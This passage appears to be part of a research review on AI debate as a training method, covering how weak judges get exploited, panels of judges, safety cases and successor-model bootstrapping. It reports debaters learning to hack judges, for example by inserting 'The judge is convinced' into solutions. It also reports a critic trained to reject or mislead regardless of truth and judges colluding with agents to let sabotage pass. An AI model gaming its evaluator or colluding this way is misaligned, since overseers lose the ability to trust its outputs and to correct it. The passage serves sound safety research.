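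Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of models. For people, they grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. The benefit looks much larger than the one single judges received, partly because majority voting pushes accuracy below 50% further down and accuracy above 50% further up. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points for the panels and by 13 for the individuals in them.

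The final accuracy of 62.5% is close to what Condorcet's formula predicts. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after the debate, and three independent judges at that level would reach about 63%. People's mistakes may therefore have been fairly independent, although 72 panels are too few to be sure. But small panels of weak judges are still weak, and if each judge is right 57.6% of the time, it would take about 60 independent judges to match the 88% that single human judges reached in the study by Khan and colleagues. Letting people talk to each other after the debate barely changed their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

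Panels of models did worse. The researchers gave each judge a true or a false belief about the subject, so that one side always had a majority of one. After the debate, majority-vote accuracy was 53.8% with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven. The extra judges brought no significant gain, as the theorem predicts for judges that share their errors. When three copies had to discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

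In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But in panels of seven drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds to adopt, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. They didn't test majority voting in mixed panels, which would have been the closest test of Condorcet's idea.

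Copying a judge is easy but nearly useless for bootstrapping. A panel of a thousand copies of a model that is right 70% of the time will still be wrong on about 30% of questions. A useful panel needs judges that make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text in similar ways may make the same ones.

### What the results imply for a human-level judge

A judge doesn't have to be as good as a person for debate to help. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the models were less accurate judges than people, but debate still raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. Gemini 3 Flash also benefited from debates about puzzles it mostly couldn't solve. These results count against the strongest version of the bootstrapping argument, which says debate is useless until someone builds an AI with general human ability.

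Being as good as a person isn't enough either. People were right 88% of the time when the debaters could show them certified quotations, but less than 60% of the time when they had to choose between two confident accounts of an unfamiliar technology. "Human level" is a poor description of what a judge needs because people's accuracy depends so much on the question and on what the debaters can prove.

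A better requirement than human-level ability is that the judge can check the objections a good critic raises on a particular kind of question. The critic must also know something the judge doesn't, or the judge could decide just as well alone. Developers can test for both before they train anything. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

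Such a test needs questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. A judge might pass a test on programming problems that a computer can check, yet fail on a dispute about the design of an experiment, where no one would notice the failure. Irving and Askell recognised this difficulty in 2019 and proposed starting with checkable subjects and moving gradually towards harder ones. Their proposal assumes that skill in judging carries over from one subject to the next, which these experiments don't show. Gemma's collapse also happened against a debater that had never practised against it, so passing such a test shows only that a judge can handle opponents that haven't yet learned its weaknesses.

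## What happens when debaters are trained against a weaker judge?

During training, debaters get thousands of chances to learn what a particular judge will accept. If the judge is weaker than the debaters, warnings from the opposing debater might still be enough to make honest answers the best way to win. Or the debaters might learn to please the judge faster than they learn to be right, and developers would then have to improve the judge first. Researchers have trained language models against weaker judges and seen both outcomes, sometimes in the same training run.

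### The training loop

Training repeats a short loop, and each repetition is called a step:

1. The model writes several debates about each question in a batch, playing both sides.
2. The judge reads each debate and gives a verdict, which becomes a number.
3. A program compares the scores of different attempts at the same question, separately for each role.
4. The program adjusts the model slightly, so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.
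5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Suppose Alice writes four solutions to a problem, and the judge scores them 0.875, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125. The average is 0.5, so training favours the first two, regardless of why the judge scored them higher. If all four had scored zero, Alice would have learned nothing from the problem.

In a longer debate, any of several turns might be responsible for a good score. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and have the model write several versions of it. They continue the debate from each version to the end and train only on the turn that varied.

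A fixed judge's mistakes are a problem because this loop makes them more common. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are correct, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong in a way that this judge usually accepts. The judge accepts 80% of the correct solutions, 20% of the ordinary mistakes, and 95% of the last group. For simplicity, assume each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

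| Rounds of training | Solutions that are correct | Solutions the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 84% | 82% |
| 20 | 49% | 88% |
| 30 | 15% | 93% |

Accuracy rises at first because ordinary mistakes disappear quickly, then falls as mistakes that were rare become common. The judge's approval rises throughout, so developers who saw only the judge's scores would think training was going well. This is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

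An opposing critic could prevent this without making the judge perfect. In this example, the critic only has to bring the judge's acceptance rate for the favoured mistakes below the 80% rate for correct solutions. But a critic that argues just as persuasively against correct solutions won't help.

Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than the task itself. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the scores a judge gave carried over to new problems better than gains from training on the true answers did. They tentatively suggest that this is because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some questions.

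### How quickly does a judge fail without an opponent?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems, with no critic. A frozen judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after 150 steps | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
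|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when trained on the true answers, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve, but they did cause the drops in its accuracy where it got worse.

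The wrong solutions that fooled the judges could look ordinary. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

The weakest judge's rate of rejecting wrong solutions had halved after about 19 steps, or roughly 1,200 judged solutions. The same drop took an estimated 190 steps with the 7-billion-parameter judge and the same model.

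All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they were judging, so being larger did not protect them. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, a judge about six times the size of its model failed sooner and more completely than a better judge that was five times the size of its model. The judge's quality seemed to matter more than its size advantage, although 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects statistically.

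If this is right, it may not be enough for a judge to keep up with its debaters, because a poor judge could fail even against poor debaters. But these models were very small, and there was no opponent to point out the mistakes.

### The first language models trained to debate

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater's reward was the judge's score for that debater's answer minus the judge's score for the other answer.

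The debaters learned to beat earlier versions of themselves, but judges were not clearly more accurate when they read stronger debaters' arguments. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge alongside the debaters, giving it the correct answers to some of the questions. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps. A second judge, given the same training but no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably become better at using arguments. The first judge's figures are averages over debaters of different strengths, so the gain came from training the judge, not from better debating.

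In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael got a clearer benefit from training the debaters. They used the same kind of question but first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and then froze it. Without this training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

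The debaters were based on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater at the end. The researchers multiplied the two scores by 7 and put them into the formula from the backflip experiment, which gave a target for how strongly the debater should prefer the first speech. Scores of 0.7 and 0.5 gave a target of 80%, while scores of 0.52 and 0.50 gave only 53%, so small differences in the judge's confidence had little influence.

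During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for making it more accurate. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge became no better at telling when they were right.

A test with GPT-4o, a judge that played no part in training, suggests why. It ranked the different versions of the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Apparently the debaters had learned to argue in ways that also convinced other judges, while the consultants had learned what worked on the training judge. By the end of training, the debaters were quoting almost twice as much of the story as at the start.

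Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side worked as well as debates with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from letting the judge compare both sides.

The experiment is good evidence that an opponent discourages judge hacking, but weak evidence about the bootstrapping problem. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was a far more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it didn't have the story.

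### What happens when debaters overtake the judge?

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested a gap in ability between the judge and the model in training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The table shows the best accuracy on new problems under each kind of training.

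| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain is small, about 2 percentage points, and less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

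Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's scores kept rising. One manipulative habit appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones held roughly steady for much longer.

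Comparing only the peaks therefore makes training without a critic look too good. Developers would need the true answers to know when to stop at the 72.6% peak. Debate is meant for questions where they don't have those answers, so they would probably train past it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a much weaker judge by preventing the same model from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Judge hacking happened faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic helped more. With her reply, final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with only a critic, although the reply had not helped the normal judge. In this experiment, more debate partly made up for a worse judge.

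In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as usual. But bad behaviour that comes from an instruction is much easier to remove than bad behaviour a model has learned in training.

These results are the strongest evidence that training can start before a judge matches the debaters' eventual ability. They are weaker evidence that it can start before the judge reaches human level, because the judge was weak only compared with the model it trained. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, and most people could not solve two-thirds of them.

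### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob, the critic, soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their companion post that accuracy then collapsed. This is likely because, when nearly all of Alice's solutions lose, her scores no longer show which ones were better.

Limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but it may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. Even within the limit, he relied partly on bluster and minor objections. Early in training he often admitted that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless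 the rules restrict the players.

In runs on easier competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B judged a stronger model. As Carro and colleagues summarise the result, training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. The critic learned to call every solution wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the four-turn version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 steps, yet the solver kept improving.

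This is possible because training depends on comparisons between solutions. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 76% of the time. If a harsh critic reduces those acceptance rates to 30% and 10%, the judge is right only 54% of the time. But a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver benefits from being right.

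An unreliable judge can therefore still be useful for training, as long as its mistakes do not favour wrong answers. The result is only suggestive, since it comes from a single set of runs. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and that the experiment limited how long it could reason.

Whether users should worry about a dishonest critic depends on which outputs they use. Developers plan to keep only Alice's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob, the critic, may lie if this makes her answers better. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues for a client regardless of guilt. But Alice and Bob are the same model in these experiments, so the training that improves her answers also teaches that model to mislead a judge.

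### Does the critic have to be trained?

Debate is supposed to stay useful because the critic improves along with the solver. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting from more samples imitates more training.

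On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Letting the judge read a critique first recovered much of the lost accuracy. But selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after preliminary runs in which training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. Both results could be right, because a fixed critic may be enough when a solver only chooses the best of ten or twenty attempts, but over thousands of attempts a solver can learn what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, and choosing among solutions to one problem can't reveal a trick that works on all of them.

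A critic that knows the right answer may still be unable to lead the judge to it. Kenton and colleagues separately trained Bob, the critic, on the true answers, and he learned to tell fairly well whether solutions were correct. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train the debaters, had found that a better critic is useful only if the judge checks what it says, and training the critic doesn't remove that requirement.

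A good judge isn't always enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models to play the prover and the estimator in prover-estimator debate. Much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the final claims were true, and the estimator learned directly from their decisions. The debaters still did not learn to make honest, reliable arguments. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards and what this kind of training can teach. But the starting model had only a billion parameters, so the failure may be due more to the models' size than to the rules.

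### Should the judge stay fixed?

| What happens to the judge | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| It stays frozen | Training needs no new human verdicts | Debaters have the whole of training to find its mistakes |
| It learns from new human verdicts on current debates | People can correct mistakes as debaters start to exploit them | It also learns the mistakes people make |
| It learns from true answers alongside the debaters | It can become better than the people who would have judged | Somebody has to know the answers |

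Most of these experiments used a frozen judge, which doesn't improve as the debaters train. This makes them a demanding test, because only the opponent and the rules can stop a debater from exploiting the judge's mistakes. A failure therefore shows only that a weak judge may be useless if it never improves.

None of the debate runs described here updated the judge with new human verdicts during training. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues used came closest, but it was trained on human verdicts about debates by people and GPT-4 models, not by the debaters being trained. Those verdicts were good enough for a short training run.

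In a longer run, people would have to supply new verdicts before the debaters did much damage. Wang's results suggest that the timing would vary greatly with the judge. The weakest judge lost half its ability to reject wrong answers about ten times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge against the same model. A better starting judge could therefore save much human work, even if it was far from human level.

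New human verdicts would correct the judge only where it disagreed with people. If both wrongly believe that 91 is prime, collecting more verdicts won't help. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating the judge, because a stronger model is also a stronger critic. Developers could use debate and update the judge as well.

The gain in Radhakrishnan's experiment came from training the judge on true answers. But Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that training debaters and judge together would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it assumes that someone already knows the truth. Radhakrishnan proposed a fairer test, in which developers would train the debaters and judge on subjects with known answers, then freeze the judge and train the debaters on a new subject. If the judge's verdicts became reliable there too, its skill would have carried over.

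### What evidence would settle the question?

A single failed run with a weak judge would not show that a human-level judge is needed before debaters can be trained, because the run could have failed for another reason. When Bob's long critiques made accuracy collapse, a word limit fixed the problem without any change to the judge. Guan and Hou's debaters failed even with judges much stronger than themselves.

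Training the same debaters against a series of judges, from very weak to human level, with the best rules available for each, would test the claim better. If accuracy eventually collapsed with every judge below human level and stayed high with those above it, the claim would look right. Wang's experiment varied the judge in this way but had no critic.

The clearest evidence that debaters can be trained before the judge reaches human level would be a frozen judge that is much worse than people at judging the debates, but whose debaters keep improving through a long training run and nearly match the accuracy of a model trained on true answers. The nearest example is the judge that Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened, but they did not ask people to judge the same debates, so nobody knows how far below human level it was.

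## Must the judge have the right values before training begins?

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close a bus route that few people use, and the judge of the debate cares only about money. Bob argues for keeping the route and truthfully points out that 40 elderly passengers have no other way to reach a doctor. The judge gives this no weight, so Bob loses, and training makes him less likely to mention the passengers next time. Eventually both debaters talk only about fuel, wages and repairs. Most people would be appalled by the answer, even though neither debater lies and the judge's sums are correct.

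*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debaters as "trained only to win the game", so they pursue truth or fairness only as far as the judge rewards it. A cleverer judge wouldn't help. If the judge cares about saving money, being able to follow longer arguments would lead debaters to find subtler ways to save it. An opposing debater can't help either, since he can win only by appealing to something the judge already cares about. Debate therefore seems to need a judge with good values from the start, because it can't produce them. If so, developers would have to align the judge first, as Irving feared in 2019.

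The claim that the judge must have the right values before training begins is hard to dispute for the bus route. It is much less convincing for a debate about whether a program has a bug, since a selfish judge and a generous one could reach the same verdict.

### Ability, aims and morals

A judge can fail because it can't tell who is right, because it isn't trying to, or because it cares about the wrong things.

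Most of the judging failures that researchers have examined closely were failures of ability, and a judge with better values would have made the same mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about common misconceptions that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen an interpretation that favoured its own answer. In two others, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater steer it towards only part of the question. People make similar mistakes. When human judges got a debate wrong in experiments by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition in 29% of cases and won the judge over with rhetoric and style in 8%.

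A judge's aims are separate from its ability to understand the evidence, since a juror who takes a bribe may understand the evidence perfectly. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge. This could work even if the debaters couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believed they could. An AI judge might also have aims of its own and favour answers that serve them.

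Moral values become necessary when the answer depends on what people should want:

| Question | What the judge must be able to do | Values the judge needs, besides wanting the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | Check a division | None |
| Does this drug lower blood pressure? | Weigh evidence from trials | Few, though someone must decide how much evidence is enough |
| Where should this person go on vacation? | Follow practical facts | Respect for the traveller's own preferences |
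| Should the city close the bus route? | Follow costs and forecasts | A sense of how to weigh money against people's needs |

The boundaries are blurry. For example, under the sample instruction in the 2018 paper, the judge rewards the most useful true statement, and usefulness depends on what somebody wants.

Moral questions also have no agreed answer against which to test the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Even a judge with no opinions might therefore train debaters towards the opinions they started with.

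### Wanting the truth is not enough

A judge who wants the right answer to win may still train debaters badly. A critic of debate made this objection in an online discussion, using the example of a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. Alice says the total is 92 and Bob says 91. The debaters are supposed to split the list, as they did with the primes, until they disagree about a sum small enough for the judge to check.

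A judge who simply votes for the more likely total has little reason to reward the debaters' arguments. Early in training the debaters are unreliable, so the judge learns almost nothing from a claim about half the list. Later, the judge has learned that Alice, who answers first, is nearly always right, and believes her without an argument. Catching her in one false sum doesn't show that Bob's total is correct. Telling the judge to reward the truth therefore seems to assume that the judge can already recognise it.

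An obvious fix, making the first debater who says something false lose, rewards silence. If Alice states a total and refuses to explain it, the judge can't catch her saying anything false, while Bob risks an attack with every sum he offers.

The most detailed reply proposed a rule that depends on how much of the debate remains. At the end, the judge makes a best guess. Before that, if nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the remaining time. If a debater challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement, and the judge decides the debate on that statement alone. Under this rule, a debater who explains an answer beats one who doesn't, and the opponent can challenge a false explanation.

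Another suggestion was to have one debater argue "yes" and the other "no", so that the judge has no reason to trust whoever answered first. This works for simple questions, but the most useful answer is often "it depends" or "the question is confused".

The replies do much to fix the incentives, but nobody has worked out how much a judge can safely conclude from a statement that a debater can defend for a given number of rounds. Early training is also less of a worry now, because pretrained debaters can explain themselves from the start.

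The exchange does add the requirement that the judge apply the rules even against its own hunch. A judge who suspects that there are 26 primes up to 100 must still rule against Alice when Bob exposes a false count. That takes discipline more than moral character, and developers can test for it.

### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Suppose a judge gets 10% of debates wrong, purely by chance. An honest debater still beats a liar nine times out of ten, so training still moves towards honesty, and the mistakes only slow learning down. If the judge were wrong at random 40% of the time, the honest debater would still win six debates in ten, but it would take about 43 times as many debates as at 10% to be equally sure that the honest debater was ahead.

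Now suppose the judge's mistakes all occur in one recognisable 10% of debates, such as those in which a debater can support the false answer with an impressively exact statistic. The judge is still 90% accurate, and a debater who is always honest still wins nine times out of ten against one who always lies. But a debater who lies only in that 10% and is otherwise honest can win every time. Training will tend to find this strategy because it wins more often. If the debaters choose their own answers, both may end up giving the same false answer, so no disagreement would alert anyone to the error.

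The judge's errors can affect well over 10% of debates, because a liar in a long argument may be able to choose which claim to falsify. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being a kind the judge gets wrong, 65% of debates with ten claims will contain at least one such claim, as will 96% of debates with 30 claims.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a possible remedy. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge has to withstand the worst claim an opponent could steer the debate towards. Most experiments, including Carro and colleagues' own, instead measure judges' average performance on statements the researchers chose.

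Real judges' mistakes are far from random. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same AI judge, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the copies always err together. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax judges. More capable judges were also less biased, but they still had some bias. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

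A debater can exploit a judge's repeated mistake only if it can predict when the judge will make it, which often seems possible. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument, such as heavy jargon and padding, taken together moved people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a deliberately weakened AI judge with no critic, the model learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its solutions.

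The judges that Elasky and colleagues studied also erred mostly by approving wrong solutions rather than rejecting correct ones. Wrong approvals made up 67% to 100% of their mistakes in full debates, depending on the pairing of models. This tendency helps a debater with a wrong solution, but it doesn't show that the debater could predict which wrong solutions would pass.

Unlike these weaknesses, some predictable mistakes are moral failings, and an overall accuracy figure can hide them just as well. Irving and Askell mention commercial programs that misidentified the gender of white men only 1% of the time but that of black women up to 34% of the time.

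### Can debate improve the judge's values?

Irving and Askell also give the best reason to think that a judge can start out prejudiced and still be useful. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers. Otherwise identical résumés received significantly more responses when the name sounded white than when it sounded African American.

A debate could expose the prejudice. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined an AI system telling the judge "You might be biased here" and suggesting they ignore the name and look at education or experience. A debater who attacked the candidate over the name would sound racist, which would put off at least some judges. Researchers could test this without knowing whom the employer should hire, because most people agree that the name shouldn't affect the answer.

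Irving argued more broadly that a wise person who has a better way to decide something can probably explain it, and that the explanation can improve other people's judgment. He acknowledged that the stated reasons might be rationalisations, but he hoped that hearing all the relevant arguments would bring people closer to what they would want if they understood the consequences.

This answers the argument about the bus route, but only for some judges. A judge who never thought about the elderly passengers may change sides when Bob mentions them, but one who has thought about them and doesn't care will not. The résumé example works because most people already believe in treating applicants fairly, so the debater only has to show that their first reaction conflicts with that belief. If a judge is happy to discriminate, debaters will learn to offer respectable-sounding excuses. Irving and Askell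 mention that an AI system might learn to use coded racial language because it convinces people.

They proposed the résumé debate as an experiment and reported no results. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, and it concerns factual beliefs. Debate helped people give up false ones, but the results were less consistent for AI judges that the researchers had told to hold a belief:

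| Judge and assigned belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate corrected Gemini in some cases but pushed Claude and GPT-5.2 further into error, though the conflicting instructions may partly explain this. But debaters have nothing to gain from trying to correct a judge that keeps its starting belief, whatever the reason.

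A learned judge would need to imitate the judgments people make after reconsidering. If developers train it on people's quick reactions to résumés, it will learn the prejudice in those reactions. It might learn to reconsider if they instead train it on the verdicts people give after hearing an objection to that prejudice.

The judge also doesn't have to settle every moral question. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain however much people reflect. They would count an AI system as aligned if it recognised what it didn't know and acted in a way that was acceptable however the uncertainty was resolved. A judge could reward Alice for saying that people disagree about the bus route and that the city should consult the passengers before deciding. But some decisions can't wait, such as which way a driver should swerve when the brakes have failed.

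### What a safety case assumes about people

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One of its main assumptions is "good human input", which means that people's judgments, or a model's imitations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the judge has to decide.

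UK AISI divides this into two claims. People's systematic errors about the facts must stay within some limit, and so must the model's systematic errors about what people would say. Random errors matter much less because they should average out during training.

The assumption doesn't require a morally good judge, but only because UK AISI restricts the agent to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, such as the one about the bus route.

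This requirement is hard to meet even for factual questions. When nobody knows the right answers, researchers can check people's verdicts for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable either. Encouraging trial results can also be misleading. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

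Another problem is that the model imitating people might deliberately misreport what they would say, perhaps by colluding with the agent it is judging. The judge doesn't need to be superhuman, so UK AISI hopes to rule this out by testing whether the judge is capable of such deception. This risk makes the bootstrapping problem worse in one respect, because a weak judge may be too limited to deceive anyone, but developers have to rely more on a judge's aims as it approaches human level.

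The sketch allows for some wrong answers, because in this setting serious harm would take many bad actions. Suppose sabotaging a project takes 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 500 actions per run, with an average of 1% bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But if they all come from a topic on which people have a blind spot, one run in 20 might have an error rate of 20% and the rest none. The average is still 1%, but that run contains about 100 bad actions.

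UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish.

### When nobody knows where the mistakes are

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores the weaker assumption that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule people's answers on up to that fraction of questions, but he has to commit beforehand to a way of choosing them. Alice wins only if her argument still holds with those answers overruled.

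If ε is 1%, Bob can overrule one answer about the numbers up to 100. Suppose the judge again thinks 91 is prime, and Alice claims that there are at least 26 primes. Bob overrules the answer about 91, and she loses. If she claims that there are at least 20, she wins even if Bob overrules an answer. The rule protects against people's mistakes, but it also prevents Alice from proving some true claims, such as that there are exactly 25 primes, because a single wrong answer is enough to change the total.

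The guarantee applies to ideal debaters with unlimited computing power, and it depends on which questions people are mostly right about. People may correctly answer 99% of the questions they usually meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every dispute to the 1% that people get wrong.

A reader pointed out that narrow subjects are also difficult. All the human judgments that bear on a rare disease, for example, might make up far less than 1% of the questions people answer. If Bob knows the topic when he chooses which judgments to overrule, he can overrule all of these, and Alice can't prove anything about the disease.

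Developers also have to choose ε without knowing the right answers. They could compare ordinary judgments with those of larger and more expert teams, or raise ε until debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly. The second option is practical, but it bases the safety margin on how large ε can be while debates remain useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

### How much alignment has to come first?

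Debates about facts require less of the judge than full value alignment. The judge has to be able to check the claims that debates end in, follow the rules, and have no hidden reason to favour one side. It can make many random mistakes, but it can't have a weakness that debaters can recognise and exploit, unless the rules protect against it. Developers could in principle establish all this without agreeing on what a good life is. In practice, finding the judge's weaknesses before the debaters do may be as hard as anything people usually call value alignment.

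Moral questions require more of the judge, though it doesn't need to know the answers already. It must care about the people affected, at least enough for a debater to appeal to that concern, and must be willing to change its mind when someone points out that its view conflicts with its own principles. Debate can build on that concern but can't create it, so it has to come from people or from a model that has already learned it from them.

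## Can judges and debaters be improved in stages?

A model that has already learned from people what to care about could judge the debates that train its successor, which could then judge the debates that train the next model, and so on. The first judge would only need to be good enough to judge debaters slightly stronger than itself, rather than already being at human level. Irving and Perry had something like this in mind in 2019, when they agreed that the judge and debaters would have to improve together. Later proposals differ mainly in who judges first and who checks the judges after that.

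### The previous model as judge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls this approach "bootstrapping". Developers use the previous generation, already aligned, as the judge when aligning a new system. Since people can't check every action, the AI judge would handle most cases and pass low-confidence ones to more reliable, human-led oversight.

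According to the paper, an earlier model that is aligned should do its best as a judge. But Google DeepMind also wants a second line of defence in case alignment has failed, and bootstrapping doesn't automatically provide one. For example, restricting which files a misaligned coding agent can change doesn't stop a misaligned judge from approving that agent's bad code.

Google DeepMind agrees with UK AISI that the simplest protection is a judge too limited to collude. For stronger judges, the paper recommends testing for collusion. A judge colluding to let a particular kind of sabotage through would have to overlook it nearly every time, because flagging even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. So if developers plant 20 examples of the sabotage, a colluding judge should miss almost all of them. The test fails if the judge can tell planted examples from real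 ones, so developers would create the planted ones by slightly altering real outputs. They could also paraphrase what the judge reads to remove hidden signals.

In an online discussion of these plans, a critic objected that no fully aligned model exists or will exist soon, so bootstrapping would start with a flawed judge. Each model would then be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less. One of the researchers behind the plans replied that alignment could improve or decline from one model to the next. A more powerful model may be better at finding situations where it would misbehave, and developers could train its successor on those.

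The critic also invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The researcher asked which measure bootstrapping would over-optimise. The judge's approval is an obvious candidate. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. A model trained that way could keep its bad habits when it became the judge.

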